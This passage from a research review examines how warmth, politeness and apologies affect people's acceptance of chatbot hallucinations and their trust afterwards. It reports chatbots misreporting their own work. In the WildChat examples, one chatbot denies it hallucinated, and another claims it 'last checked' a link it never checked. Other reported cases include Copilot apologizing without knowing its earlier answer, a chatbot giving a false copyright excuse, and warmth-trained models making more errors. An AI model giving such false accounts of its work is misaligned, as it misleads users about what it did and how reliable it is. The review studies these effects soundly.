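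Instructing two of the models to be warm, without further training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. Instructions are much cheaper than training, so many more companies can use them. Still, all five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at staying accurate while sounding friendly.

The experiment measured models' errors, not people's beliefs, but warmth's effects on the two would compound. Suppose a neutral chatbot gives 20 false answers in 100 and its users accept half of them, which leaves them with 10 false beliefs. If warmth training adds 7.4 errors, and a warm style raises acceptance from one-half to two-thirds, as the estimate from Yazan and colleagues suggests, users end up with about 18 false beliefs. Either change alone would give 13 or 14. This is a rough illustration, since the two experiments used different models and questions, but it shows why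 an experiment with fixed answers may understate the harm from warmth.

Politeness markers may not affect a model's accuracy the way Ibrahim and colleagues' training did. They trained models to be empathetic and close to the user, and a model can write "with respect" without being either. Pak and colleagues used prewritten replies, so their result can't show whether politeness markers affect a model's accuracy.

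### Why did politeness have the opposite effect?

The experiments on people differ in several ways besides the style they tested.

| Experiment | Style tested | Task | Outcome | How people could learn of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues | Politeness markers, in formal prose | 30 quiz questions, 9 answered falsely | Quiz choices and trust ratings | Their result appeared after each question |
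| Yazan and colleagues | Emojis, emotional language and praise | 6 quiz questions, 3 answered falsely | Quiz choices | They could search the web |
| Liao and Sundar | Greetings, small talk, memory and a typing effect | A health chat with false claims | Ratings of trust and credibility | Some could, or had to, click to check |

The conclusion can depend on which outcome a study measures. If Pak and colleagues had collected only trust ratings, they would probably have concluded that politeness had no effect. Even two measures based on the same quiz choices can differ. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warmth made people agree with the chatbot's wrong answers more often, but it did not reliably reduce how many of those questions they got right. Many people who rejected the chatbot's answer chose a different wrong one, so a person could be less influenced by the chatbot without being better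 informed.

But the difference between ratings and choices can't explain the whole conflict, because both quiz experiments counted how often people chose the chatbot's wrong answer. Politeness markers lowered that number, while warmth raised it.

The wording seems the most likely explanation. Pak and colleagues' polite replies were also more formal, so the polite chatbot may have been less conversational in Liao and Sundar's terms. Its formality could have made it seem more robotic and so strengthened the negative machine heuristic that Aida's chattiness weakened. Both findings would then depend on how conversational the chatbot seemed, with politeness itself playing little part.

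This would explain why the polite group was warier, but not why it was better at telling true answers from false ones. People who believe machines are cold and mechanical should doubt true answers too, but the polite group accepted nearly as many true answers as the neutral group did. Something else, such as closer reading, must have helped.

Feedback may also have mattered, because Pak and colleagues' students soon learned from it that the chatbot made mistakes. People who know this might check an answer more closely when its wording is odd or formal, while people who have never caught the system in an error might find the same wording reassuring. Yazan and colleagues describe no such feedback in their procedure. But feedback alone can't have been enough, since the students with the neutral chatbot also received it and still accepted 83% of the hallucinations.

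People also had different chances to become suspicious in these tasks. A student who read 30 replies could form a view of the chatbot and revise it, whereas Aida's users had one short conversation. The topic may matter too, since most people have some reason to doubt that ginger outperforms chemotherapy, while very few know who designed Hearst Castle. But neither the length of the task nor the difficulty of spotting errors explains very well why the effect would reverse rather than shrink.

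A single experiment could test the main explanations. Researchers would write every true and false quiz answer in four versions: formal or chatty, each with and without politeness markers. A chatty, polite reply might be "Hi again! If you don't mind my saying so, it was Julia Morgan." Half the people in each of the four groups would see their result after every question, and the other half would see their results only at the end. Before the experiment, other readers would rate the replies to check that the polite ones seemed polite and that true and false replies sounded equally certain and natural. The researchers would record quiz choices and trust ratings.

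If formality protects people, they should accept fewer hallucinations in the formal replies, with or without the politeness markers. If politeness protects them, the markers should reduce acceptance in the chatty replies too. If the benefit depends on knowing that the chatbot makes mistakes, it should shrink, or even reverse, among people who get no feedback.

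## How do people react when they find that a chatbot has made something up?

Suppose the lawyer learns that *Harlow v. Coastal Airways* does not exist. She might doubt the chatbot's other answers, look up every case it gives her from now on, or stop using it for research, and she could do one of these without the others. Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm, describes a review article by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey that distinguishes skepticism (recognizing that an answer is wrong or needs checking) from verification and reliance. According to the review, researchers often confuse the three.

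Most people who notice an error seem to become warier but keep using the chatbot. It is less clear how long the wariness lasts, because the studies below either questioned people only once or looked at single conversations.

### How much trust do people lose?

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey about people's experiences with ChatGPT, run in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers used their university, LinkedIn and email to recruit 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Five had never used such a chatbot. Of the other 187, 49% said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant one.

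The 49% who answered "unchanged" may include people who had never experienced a hallucination, so the figure doesn't show how many users kept their trust after one. Only 68% said they had experienced a hallucination, and the rest had not or weren't sure. If all of the rest answered "unchanged", only a quarter of the people who had experienced a hallucination (17 of the 68 percentage points) kept their trust intact. If none of the rest did, the share would be 72%. This assumes that both percentages cover the same 187 people. Ryser and colleagues have published the anonymized responses, so someone could work out the real figure.

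Trust that stays the same after an error can be high or low. One participant had been "very skeptical from the beginning" and had little trust to lose, while another, who usually got good answers, put their trust at 90% to 95%.

Knowing about hallucinations beforehand seems to have affected how people reacted. Most participants (82%) already knew about them, and some of these described losing trust gradually. But at least two people who reported a significant loss of trust had not known, and they probably lost it during the survey, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". People who have just learned that chatbots hallucinate have reason to doubt every past answer, while those who already knew can treat a new error as one more case. The 31% therefore partly reflects the effect of the survey.

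About 9% of participants described an emotional reaction, such as annoyance, worry or ironic amusement. Most changes in behavior were modest. Two people said they had cut back, another had returned to "normal 'googling'", and another had become a bit suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. One pointed out that humans make mistakes too. However, almost all the participants were current users, so the survey will have missed many of the people who quit after a bad error.

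### Trusting less when the answer matters

Eleven percent of participants said they adjusted their trust to the importance of the task. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be harmless, but said that "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%". Ryser and colleagues interpret such answers as calibrated trust.

This seems slightly wrong, because the importance of a question doesn't determine how likely the chatbot is to get it right. Importance is a reason to check more, even if trust stays the same. Suppose a share p of answers are false, an undetected error wastes L minutes of work, and a check takes c minutes and always catches the error. Checking saves time on average when p × L > c. If 5% of answers are false and a check takes five minutes, it is worth checking when an error would waste more than 100 minutes. The lawyer should check a citation for a court filing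 and might skip one for a dinner-party anecdote, while trusting both equally. Participants may have meant something like this, or they may have found that their important questions were also the harder ones.

A quarter of participants said they checked answers according to what was at stake. In all, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% did so selectively, and 11% never did. Some of the selective checkers went by instinct, including one who verified answers only if they seemed "wrong or unclear". Ryser and colleagues recommend that users draw on intuition as part of their judgement, particularly when they can't check, but warn that it can mislead. A user would catch a clumsy error by instinct, but *Harlow* looks just like a real case, so a lawyer who checked only odd-looking citations would file it.

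The figures for checking chatbot answers are probably too high. Some participants said they always verified answers but then admitted accepting summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues also cite a survey by the accounting firm EY in which only 27% of people in Germany said they verified AI content. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, about a third of people never opened a non-AI website.

Reports of lost trust have a similar weakness, because people have to remember how much they trusted the chatbot before. People can also report only the errors they noticed. Someone who believed ten invented facts could honestly report no hallucinations and no loss of trust.

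### What happens when researchers label an answer as false

An experiment can ensure that everyone learns of the same error. Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, showed 546 people, most of them students, an exchange with a chatbot about the approval of a Chinese quantum-encryption standard. They chose the topic because few people would know anything about it. Half the participants read that experts had verified the answer as accurate, and the other half read that it contained false or fabricated information. Both groups saw the same answer, so one of the two labels had to be false.

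Participants then rated their trust, frustration, cognitive dissonance and perceived control. Cognitive dissonance is discomfort when beliefs and behavior clash, here doubts about relying on the chatbot. Perceived control is the belief that the chatbot's errors can be prevented or corrected.

Participants also answered questions about dependence, which in this experiment means using a chatbot to escape personal problems, struggling to cut down, feeling uncomfortable without it, and letting it interfere with work or study. Ordinary reliance on a chatbot does not count as dependence.

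| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Labelled accurate | Labelled false | Effect size, Cohen's d | Path to dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.50 | 4.43 | 1.20 | −0.57 |
| Cognitive dissonance | 2.92 | 5.14 | 2.45 | +0.44 |
| Perceived control | 4.67 | 3.71 | 1.12 | −0.18 |
| Frustration | 2.51 | 4.25 | 1.99 | −0.36 |
| Dependence | 3.25 | 2.94 | 0.38 | n/a |

Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, shown here without its sign. Researchers usually call 0.8 large, so the label had very large effects on all four reactions and a smaller one on dependence. But the experiment had no group without a label. The experts' endorsement may have raised trust, so we can't tell how much the news of a hallucination lowered it.

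The last column comes from a mediation analysis, which divides the gap in dependence among the four reactions. The path for each reaction is the product of two numbers. Trust ratings were 1.076 points lower with the false label, and dependence was 0.528 points higher for each additional point of trust among people with the same label and the same other reactions. The path for trust is −1.076 × 0.528 = −0.568. The four paths add up to −0.679, but the gap in dependence was −0.319. The four reactions don't account for the remaining difference of +0.360 between the two groups.

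Liu and colleagues argue that people find a chatbot reassuring if they trust it and believe they can fix its errors, so losing that trust or confidence should weaken their attachment. Frustration should also weaken it, because a frustrating chatbot gives less relief. They expect dissonance to strengthen attachment, since someone who feels uneasy about relying on the chatbot but doesn't want to lose its help may treat the error as an exception and go on needing it.

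The dissonance path is the most interesting of the four and the least secure. In the raw data, people with more dissonance reported less dependence (a correlation of −0.33). The relationship becomes positive only when the analysis compares people with the same label, trust, perceived control and frustration. Dependence could also cause the dissonance, since someone who already can't do without a chatbot has more reason to feel uneasy on reading that it makes things up.

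Liu and colleagues describe the paths as associations because the experiment assigned labels but not trust or unease, and participants rated everything in one sitting. The dependence questions concern habits that take months to form, which a minute or so of reading can't have changed. The label more likely changed how people described their habits.

The two groups were not very well matched, either. Students made up 78% of the group that saw the accurate label and 63% of the other, a difference that would rarely arise by chance if people had been assigned individually. A facilitator showed the answer to several people at once, so whole sessions may have received the same label. If so, the results are less certain than they would be if all 546 people had been assigned individually. The mismatch itself probably matters little, since the gap in dependence stays at about 0.31 after adjusting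 for education and occupation.

Liu and colleagues also expected the strength of the links between the four reactions and dependence to vary with AI literacy and with self-efficacy, which is confidence in being able to complete tasks with a chatbot. Only one of their eight predictions held up. Each extra point of perceived control went with 0.26 points more dependence among people with low literacy, but only 0.04 points more among people with high literacy, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who know many ways of using these tools may care less whether a single bad answer seems fixable. Self-efficacy didn't reliably change any of the four links. The literacy questions asked people to rate their own skill at things like writing prompts, so the result doesn't show that literate users are better at spotting hallucinations.

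### Wrong advice from a shopping assistant

Abbas, Junaid and Smerat studied a more everyday error, bad shopping advice. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes their work. They first interviewed 25 consumers who had received incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then gave 590 people in 15 European countries a short scenario in which an AI assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with a hallucination. People who read the hallucinated version were much more likely to feel that the assistant had failed their expectations, with an average score of 4.48, compared with 2.18 for those who read the accurate one.

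The researchers' model links this disappointment to more skepticism and checking, then to a lower opinion of the assistant's competence, and finally to an adjustment of trust. People who adjusted their trust more were less willing to keep using the assistant or buy the product, and more likely to criticize it to others. Once the model included trust adjustment, the wrong answer had no significant direct effect on these intentions. Nordqvist concludes that the commercial risk appears to depend on whether shoppers still think the assistant is dependable.

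That is plausible, but another result from the same study is a reason to be cautious about such chains. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see a notice meant to make the system more transparent. People who *perceived* the system as transparent tended to react differently to the error, but the notice itself did not significantly reduce disappointment. People who already liked the assistant may have perceived it as more transparent, and the same could be true of trust.

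The research also measured intentions rather than purchases. A shopper who says she would stop using an assistant may use it again the next day because it is quicker than reading 40 reviews.

### Reading about an error and finding one

The participants in Liu and colleagues' study read that an answer was false. They hadn't asked the question, didn't need the answer and knew too little about encryption standards to judge it. But if the lawyer finds the error herself, she has relied on the chatbot's answer, perhaps for an hour's work, and can see exactly what is wrong with it.

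Finding an error could therefore hurt trust more than being told about it, but it could also hurt trust less. A lawyer who catches *Harlow* by checking a database may conclude that she can catch the next error too, while a lawyer who hears about it from a colleague knows that it fooled her. People who find errors may also know more about the subject or, like the people who checked in Yazan and colleagues' quiz, be less trusting to begin with. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give two groups the same error and arrange for one group to discover it.

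### What users do in real conversations

Records of ordinary chats show people responding to errors they found themselves. The master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) examines WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The Allen Institute for AI collected them from April 2023 to April 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to share their chats.

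Erdal searched for objections such as "wrong" and for repeated apologies from the chatbot, and found 24 conversations in which a user objected to an error and kept pursuing it. He analyzed six of them closely. He describes four things that users do: contradict the chatbot, test it with a question they can already answer, propose a cause for the error, or complain. The sample can't show how common each of these is. It also leaves out users who noticed an error and left without replying, which may be the most common reaction.

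One user asked a chatbot to describe the asteroid Perdix. The chatbot replied with nearly 300 words, beginning with the catalog number 11195. The user asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" The chatbot apologized, agreed and described the asteroid again, but did not explain the mistake.

The user then asked the chatbot why it had given the wrong number and whether it had hallucinated. It replied that this was "not a hallucination but rather an error in the information provided". When the user politely insisted, it said it could not hallucinate because it had no sensations. The user pointed out that AI hallucination is a well-known phenomenon, and the chatbot explained the term correctly but still would not apply it to its own mistake. Finally, the user asked where the wrong number had come from, and the chatbot suggested that it might have mixed up two pieces of information.

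The user spent four of seven messages trying to find out why the chatbot got the number wrong, but got no useful explanation because the chatbot has no record of why it produced that number. Within minutes of catching the error, the user relied on the chatbot for the same subject again, asking for a brief overview of "Perdix (8758)". The conversation ended after the chatbot provided it. The user had challenged only the number, and knowing that one fact didn't help them check the rest of the 300 words.

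Another user put up with much more. They wanted a paragraph about *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a real Canadian case about a patient's right to have her respirator disconnected. The chatbot first described a woman sterilized without her consent, and repeated this when the user typed the case name again. When the user opened a new chat, it described a teenager whose parents refused blood transfusions. After two corrections, it said Nancy B. was in a vegetative state and then in a coma. The user finally pasted in 175 words of accurate information, which the chatbot paraphrased. Eleven hours later, the user came back to the same chat for more help with essays.

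Erdal argues that users treat chatbots partly as tools and partly as people who must answer for what they do. The Nancy B. user fits this description: they restarted the chatbot like a frozen computer and later thanked it. But contradicting a chatbot can be practical rather than social, because the correction becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next answer and can improve that answer.

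Users can also test a chatbot for a practical purpose. A user looking for ancient Greek texts about Olympic crowns opened a passage the chatbot had quoted and found that the quotation wasn't there. When the user reported this, the chatbot gave a longer version of the same false quotation. The user then asked for the full text of the passage, which was already available on the website. The chatbot produced an even longer false version, and the user left without replying.

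Complaints are harder to explain as attempts to get a better answer. After a chatbot gave several wrong links to a page of laptop drivers, one user gave up and wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The chatbot apologized and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked the link.

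## Which apology do people prefer after an error?

If the lawyer tells the chatbot that *Harlow v. Coastal Airways* does not exist, the chatbot will almost certainly apologize. It may also explain how it came to invent the case, or say that this must be stressful so close to a deadline. People tend to prefer apologies that explain the error, but the preference is modest, and after an invented citation it is too weak to be sure it exists.

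### Three apologies for an invented citation

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared three types of apology. A rote apology is just "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology adds an explanation of how the error happened, and an empathic one adds a statement about the harm to the user.

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analyzed the choices of 162 of them. Participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In the first, Alice asks for a reference on mindfulness and productivity, and the chatbot gives her a journal article that doesn't exist. In the second, she says she likes problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, so she asks whether it would have told a boy the same thing. In the third, the chatbot gets the time of her reservation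 wrong because of a time-zone mix-up.

After Alice objected, participants saw two of the three apologies and picked the one they preferred. Each person made nine choices, one for every pair of apologies in every conversation. These were the apologies for the invented article:

| Type | What the chatbot wrote |
|---|---|
| Rote | "I'm sorry." |
| Explanatory | "I'm sorry," and then, as the reason for its mistakes, "I generate responses based on patterns in my training data without realtime verification" |
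| Empathic | "I am so sorry," and then a warning that false references can cause "frustrations in research, wasted time, and doubts about academic honesty" |

All three continued with the same real article on mindfulness, and Alice thanked the chatbot.

### What people chose

Ashktorab and colleagues found that, over all three conversations, people preferred explanatory apologies most, empathic ones second and rote ones least. They ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a positive score s. The chance that a person picks apology A over apology B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)), so an apology with a score of 1.5 would be chosen over one with a score of 1 in 60% of comparisons.

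People picked the explanatory apology in about 60% of the comparisons that included it, the empathic one in about 49% and the rote one, a bare "I'm sorry", in about 41%. With no preference, people would have picked each one half the time. These figures are estimates based on the percentages the paper gives for people's reasons. For example, the rarest reason for choosing an explanatory apology accounts for 0.19% of those choices, which is one in 533, and every other percentage for that apology fits the same total. The totals for the three apologies add up to 1,338 choices, slightly more than the 1,326 in the main analysis, so the estimates are not exact.

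The results also depended on the error.

| Comparison | Wrong reservation time | Biased career advice | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory or empathic | Explanatory (p < 0.001) | Empathic (p = 0.001) | No clear preference (p = 0.205) |
| Explanatory or rote | Explanatory (p < 0.001) | No clear preference (p = 0.333) | No clear preference (p = 0.040) |
| Empathic or rote | Empathic (p = 0.005) | Empathic (p < 0.001) | No clear preference (p = 0.434) |

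Because the researchers made three comparisons for each error, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.017. A p-value of 0.040, which would normally count as significant, did not meet that threshold.

After the invented citation, the explanatory apology still came first and the rote one last, so people weren't necessarily indifferent. By a rough calculation that treats every choice as independent, p = 0.040 corresponds to about 57 people in 100 choosing the explanatory apology over the rote one. A larger experiment might well confirm this small preference.

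Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people lack a model for how to respond to a hallucination. A person who confidently made up an article might seem like a compulsive liar, but compulsive liars tend to deny it when caught, whereas chatbots apologize at once.

The wording of the explanations may be a simpler reason. In the reservation conversation, the chatbot said it hadn't accounted for the time difference, which identifies the mistake and helps Alice see why the new time is right. The explanation for the invented article describes how the chatbot writes all its answers, including the correct ones. Alice can't learn from it why this reference was false, and it implies that the next one could be false too.

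Research on robots gives this idea some support. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarizes work by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed, specific explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements of failure. But if developers pushed a chatbot to explain its errors in detail, it might hallucinate an explanation that people prefer to a generic one.

### The reasons people gave

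When people chose an explanatory apology, they said 51% of the time that they appreciated the explanation, and 7% of the time that it would help them use the chatbot better in future. When they rejected one, they called it unnecessary detail 19% of the time and an excuse or blame-shifting 12% of the time.

The explanatory apology did badly after the biased career advice partly because it sounded like an excuse. It attributed the chatbot's assumption about women to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought this justified the sexism instead of taking responsibility for it. This explanation placed the cause partly inside the chatbot and partly outside it. Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) separately tested the difference between internal and external causes.

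People who chose empathic apologies mostly liked the acknowledgement of harm (26%) or the sincere, warm style (25%). Some who rejected them found the same style insincere, patronizing or groveling.

People preferred the rote apology mainly because it was short, which they gave as a reason for 61% of their choices of it. Some of them might have preferred no apology at all, but the experiment didn't offer that option. In *Apologies*, an undated page of design guidance for its voice assistant, Google advises designers to generally avoid apologies and offer solutions, because saying sorry too often can irritate users and weaken their confidence.

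Preferences also varied with personality. People who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies and less likely to choose rote ones. For example, if one person had a 43% chance of choosing the empathic apology, someone who scored four points higher on the seven-point small-talk scale would have a 57% chance. People who wanted to understand and control chatbots favored explanations.

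More surprisingly, people who thought chatbots had less agency, meaning less ability to think, plan and understand feelings, chose empathic apologies more often. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that sympathetic words may make up for the missing human qualities. The evidence for the association is fairly weak (p = 0.024), because the researchers tested eight characteristics for each of three apologies, and about one of those 24 tests should look significant by chance. They also don't describe adjusting for each person making several choices, and without that adjustment the p-values would be too small.

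### How serious did each error seem?

Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each error would make them angry and that they would stop using the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 7, the combined averages were 3.69 for the hallucination, 3.43 for the factual error and 3.27 for the biased answer. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.083), and all three averages were below the midpoint of 4.

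People also answered a question about whether they would trust the chatbot to be correct the next time. They were less willing to trust it after the hallucination (p = 0.0016) and after the biased answer than after the factual error. Their willingness did not differ reliably between the hallucination and the biased answer.

In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, people seem to have expected further errors after a hallucination without being clearly more ready to stop using the chatbot. This would fit the ChatGPT conversations that Erdal studied, in which some users caught an error and then asked for more help with the same subject. Ashktorab and colleagues interpret their own result as showing that hallucinations are the error most likely to make people stop using a chatbot, but that result came from a question about trust in the next answer. Their question about stopping went into the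 severity score, which showed no reliable difference.

In written comments, 18% of people expressed distrust after the hallucination, compared with 9% after the factual error. But 20% said their trust would depend on how the chatbot performed in future, another 20% accepted that AI makes mistakes, and 15% planned to change how they used it. One participant contrasted a time-zone mix-up with "making an entirely fictional article up", which they called a major problem.

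The time-zone mistake and the hallucination differed in more than whether the chatbot had invented something. A time-zone mistake is familiar and easy to understand, and 12% of comments blamed it on the user's input or behavior, compared with 4% for the hallucination. A factual error without such an excuse, such as a wrong date for a real court case, might have reduced trust in the chatbot as much as the invented article did.

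### Who did participants think was responsible?

Participants rated chatbots an average of 2.53 out of 7 for control over and responsibility for what they do. When asked to explain their ratings, 39% said a chatbot is just a program, 31% said the humans behind it are responsible, and 30% described it as a machine without consciousness that nobody can hold accountable.

These categories overlap. The second covers users as well as developers, because some people thought users should check the output. The percentages match 77, 60 and 59 people out of 195, so they seem to include the 33 people the researchers excluded from the main analysis.

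Ashktorab and colleagues argue that people's views about responsibility influenced how they interpreted the apologies. Some comments fit this, such as complaints about shifting blame. However, the researchers included responsibility ratings in their statistical models of apology preferences and did not list them among the significant predictors. Someone who thinks a chatbot is just a program may still prefer one apology to another, as they might prefer one recorded message to another.

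### Being liked is different from being trusted

As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, participants hadn't relied on the false answer themselves; they only watched Alice. Every apology came with a successful fix, so the experiment can't show which apology works best when the chatbot's second answer is wrong too, as happened repeatedly to the user who asked ChatGPT about Nancy B.

The invented citation is a clear example of why preference may be a poor guide to safety. Alice accepted the replacement article at once, although it came from the chatbot that had just invented one. The explanatory apology gave her a good reason to look up the new article, because in it the chatbot said that it doesn't verify its answers. A useful test would have replaced the real article with another invented one and counted how many people checked it after each apology, since the apology people liked least might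 have led the most people to check.

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) measured trust after an error, but they varied who made the correction, not its wording. They recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The claim was later corrected by Drew for one group, by a webpage for another, and by an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry for the rest.

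People rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the webpage's. Belief in the false claim fell by about the same amount in all three groups. (The test statistics imply that the analysis covered only 102 of the 120 people.)

People trusted Drew more after it corrected itself than after an outside correction. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but this goes slightly too far. People rated Drew only at the end, and no group used a version that made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether trust fell despite the self-correction.

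Higher trust may not have been justified, either. One participant said the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, and Drew had learned nothing. A real chatbot that catches its own mistakes without prompting deserves some credit, but one that apologizes only after the user has found the mistake, as Alice did and as the lawyer would, hasn't shown that it can catch them itself.

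### Thanking the customer, and making a joke

*When and Why Saying "Thank You" Is Better Than Saying "Sorry"* (2019), a paper on customer service, proposed that companies thank customers after a failure instead of apologizing. Thanking customers shifts attention from the company's fault to the customers' merits, such as patience.

In *Appreciation vs. apology*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments based on written scenarios and found that customers were more satisfied when a shopping chatbot thanked them than when it apologized. Drawing on politeness theory, they linked the effect to concern for face, in Brown and Levinson's sense. The effect varied with how much time pressure the customers were under.

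Apologies can still help. In *Comparing the Effects of Courteous vs. Humorous Apologies for Chatbot Service Recovery*, a Korean study, Seo (2024) notes that Song and colleagues also found customers more satisfied with an apology than without one. Seo points out that the participants in Song's study were Chinese, and that Koreans might find it odd if a chatbot thanked them after failing to do what they had asked.

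Thanks also suit some errors better than others. "Thank you for your patience" makes sense when a chatbot has lost track of a conversation, the kind of failure that interested Song and colleagues. It could sound evasive to a lawyer who has just discovered that *Harlow* is invented. "Thank you for catching that" might work better, because it credits her with finding the error and admits that there was one. Nobody seems to have compared either phrase with an apology after a hallucination.

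Seo compared courteous and humorous apologies in an experiment with 138 Korean adults. They imagined that a T-shirt they had ordered a week earlier hadn't arrived, and asked a working chatbot when it would come. The chatbot couldn't help and apologized. For 71 people the apology was courteous and said sorry in several different ways, and for the other 67 it was jokey and included the Korean equivalent of "haha".

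| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Courteous apology | Humorous apology |
|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | 3.03 | 2.13 |
| Satisfaction with the apology | 2.38 | 1.97 |
| Intention to keep using the chatbot | 3.02 | 2.39 |

The courteous apology did better on all three measures, and each difference was statistically significant. Seo's analysis links most of the difference in people's intention to keep using the chatbot to how sincere the apology seemed. This is plausible, but people who already disliked the chatbot may have given it low ratings on everything.

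Seo concludes that a chatbot can recover effectively from a failure without passing the customer to a human. The ratings don't support this very well. Even the courteous apology scored well below the midpoint on every measure, and most customers were still dissatisfied after a polite apology that came without information about the T-shirt. The study also had no group that received no apology.

The humorous apology may also not have been very funny. Recipients rated its humor only 3.87 out of 7, so a funnier one might have worked better. Seo suggests that humor could work after minor errors. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan to test this idea with a simulated warehouse robot. They expect a humorous apology to restore more trust than a generic one after a small mistake, but no more, or even less, after a serious mistake.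 An invented precedent in a court filing would presumably count as a serious mistake.

### Sympathy and displayed reasoning

There is little evidence on whether sympathy helps after a hallucination. *From Hallucination to Trust* (2024) proposes an experiment on this question but reports no results. Participants would see a conversation with an AI tour guide that had hallucinated. Some versions would include sympathetic phrases, such as "I really feel your frustration", and some would show the chatbot's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers predict that sympathy will make the chatbot seem more helpful and improve users' mood. They expect a stronger effect when the hallucination departs from what the user asked than when it gets a fact about the world wrong.

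In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, people did not reliably prefer the empathic apology to a bare "I'm sorry" after the invented citation, so the prediction about sympathy has little support so far. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school describes research in which emotional apologies worked less well from chatbots than from humans. Professor Shen, one of the researchers, explains that people may find a chatbot's emotional apology less sincere. *When customers know it's AI* argues on theoretical grounds that customers may feel let down if an apology moves them and they later learn that AI wrote it.

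Unlike an explanatory apology, displayed reasoning is visible to users before they know anything is wrong. If the lawyer saw the steps that led to *Harlow*, she might spot a gap in them, but a neat series of steps might also make *Harlow* more convincing. Researchers would need to include correct answers to tell these effects apart, as with Liao and Sundar's health assistant.

### Can a chatbot really apologize?

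Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), argue that it can't. All three also worked on the experiment with Alice. They begin with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility, feeling sorrow or guilt, and committing to not doing it again. Chatbot apologies lack most of these features, but so do many genuine human apologies. Smith describes an ideal rather than a minimum, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments.

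Saying "I apologize" is itself an act, like an umpire's call, and the person apologizing must see the wrong as their own. Chatbots write "I" because their training text is full of first-person sentences. Repeating such sentences doesn't give a system a first-person point of view, just as hearing someone say "I am angry" doesn't make listeners conclude that they are angry themselves.

Their moral argument is that an apology repairs a relationship because the speaker can commit to behaving differently and the listener can hold them to it. Many chatbots keep nothing from a conversation once the user closes it. Even if a chatbot does better next time, the improvement doesn't come from a decision expressed in its apology.

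Chatbots also apologize whether or not they have done anything wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, although it had no information about what that answer had been. In another, a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama why it couldn't provide links to its sources. It falsely gave copyright as one reason, and withdrew that reason and apologized again only after the user objected.

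Magnus and colleagues reject one possible defense of chatbot apologies, that users are engaged in harmless make-believe. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed this account for chatbots' factual statements. When a chatbot writes that Julia Morgan designed Hearst Castle, a user can treat the words as if someone had asserted them and then decide whether to believe them. This pretense is useful because it leads to information about the castle. Magnus and colleagues accept Mallory's account for the sake of argument, but say it doesn't extend to apologies, because pretending that a chatbot is sorry leads only to an imaginary feeling.

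This seems right about remorse, but an explanatory apology also makes a factual claim about the tool, in this case that the chatbot answers without checking. That claim gives the lawyer a reason to look up the next case, even if she doesn't imagine that the chatbot regrets anything. The chatbot could tell her the same thing without apologizing.

Users may also respond to a chatbot's words as an apology even if philosophers conclude that they aren't one. Magnus and colleagues accept this and cite research showing that people apply social rules to computers. A chatbot's apology may make someone feel better even if, on reflection, they would call it empty. Ashktorab and colleagues needed only the weaker claim that users respond this way, because they were studying reactions to text that would count as an apology if a person sincerely wrote it. If people who see less agency in chatbots do choose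 empathic apologies more often, people can like sympathetic words without believing that the chatbot feels sympathy.

The objection matters more for what users conclude about the next answer. A friend's apology is some evidence that she will be more careful, because people who regret a mistake often try not to repeat it. The chatbot's apology for *Harlow* gives the lawyer no such evidence. Magnus and colleagues allow that better chatbots might apologize only when they were wrong, and more strongly when the error was worse. The lawyer could then learn something about the error from an apology, which she can't do when the chatbot apologizes after every complaint.

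## Does it matter whom the chatbot blames for the error?

When the lawyer objects that *Harlow v. Coastal Airways* does not exist, the chatbot can name a cause for the error as well as apologize. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people generally prefer apologies with an explanation, but an explanation can put the blame in very different places. These invented replies all respond to the same false citation:

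| What the reply blames | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| The chatbot itself | "I made that case up. I should have said that I couldn't find one." |
| Its data | "The court records I learned from were out of date." |
| Its developers | "My developers trained me to answer even when I'm unsure." |
| The user's question | "You didn't say which country's courts you meant, so I had to guess." |

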